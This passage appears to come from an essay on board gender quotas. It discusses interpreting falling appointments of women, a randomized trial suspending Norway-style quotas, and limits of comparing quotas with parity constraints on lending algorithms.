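A drop in appointments of women can also be harmless. DPA's *No progress in women's board share at Germany's largest listed firms* (2026) reports that the share of women among newly elected shareholder representatives is at its lowest this decade. Boards that already have many women can appoint fewer for a while and stay balanced. A regulator should therefore compare how many women join with how many leave.

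The most direct test is to suspend the quota for some companies. Suppose a government suspends it for 100 randomly chosen companies for four years and keeps it for 100 others. If each company appoints one director a year, each group makes 400 appointments, and the trial could reliably detect a fall of about 10 percentage points in women's share of appointments, from 40%. The government should say in advance how large a fall would bring the quota back. However, companies that expect the quota to return may behave as if it had never ended. The EU directive has the same problem, because it frees companies from its selection rules once they reach the target but applies the rules again if they fall below it.

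### Limits of the comparison with automated decisions

Imposing parity on an algorithm could do harm even though Norway's quota did not. A company that needs more women directors can search beyond the usual candidates, and Norwegian companies evidently found good ones, but a lending algorithm can choose only among the people who applied. A bad loan also harms a borrower more than a failed appointment harms a director, who usually loses only the post.

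We also can't learn about feedback through data from the quota, because no model was retrained on the appointments it produced. The lack of wider benefits in Norway doesn't count against the imaginary bank's first loans either, because the bank would lend directly to many of the people it wants to help, while a few hundred board seats could help most women only indirectly.
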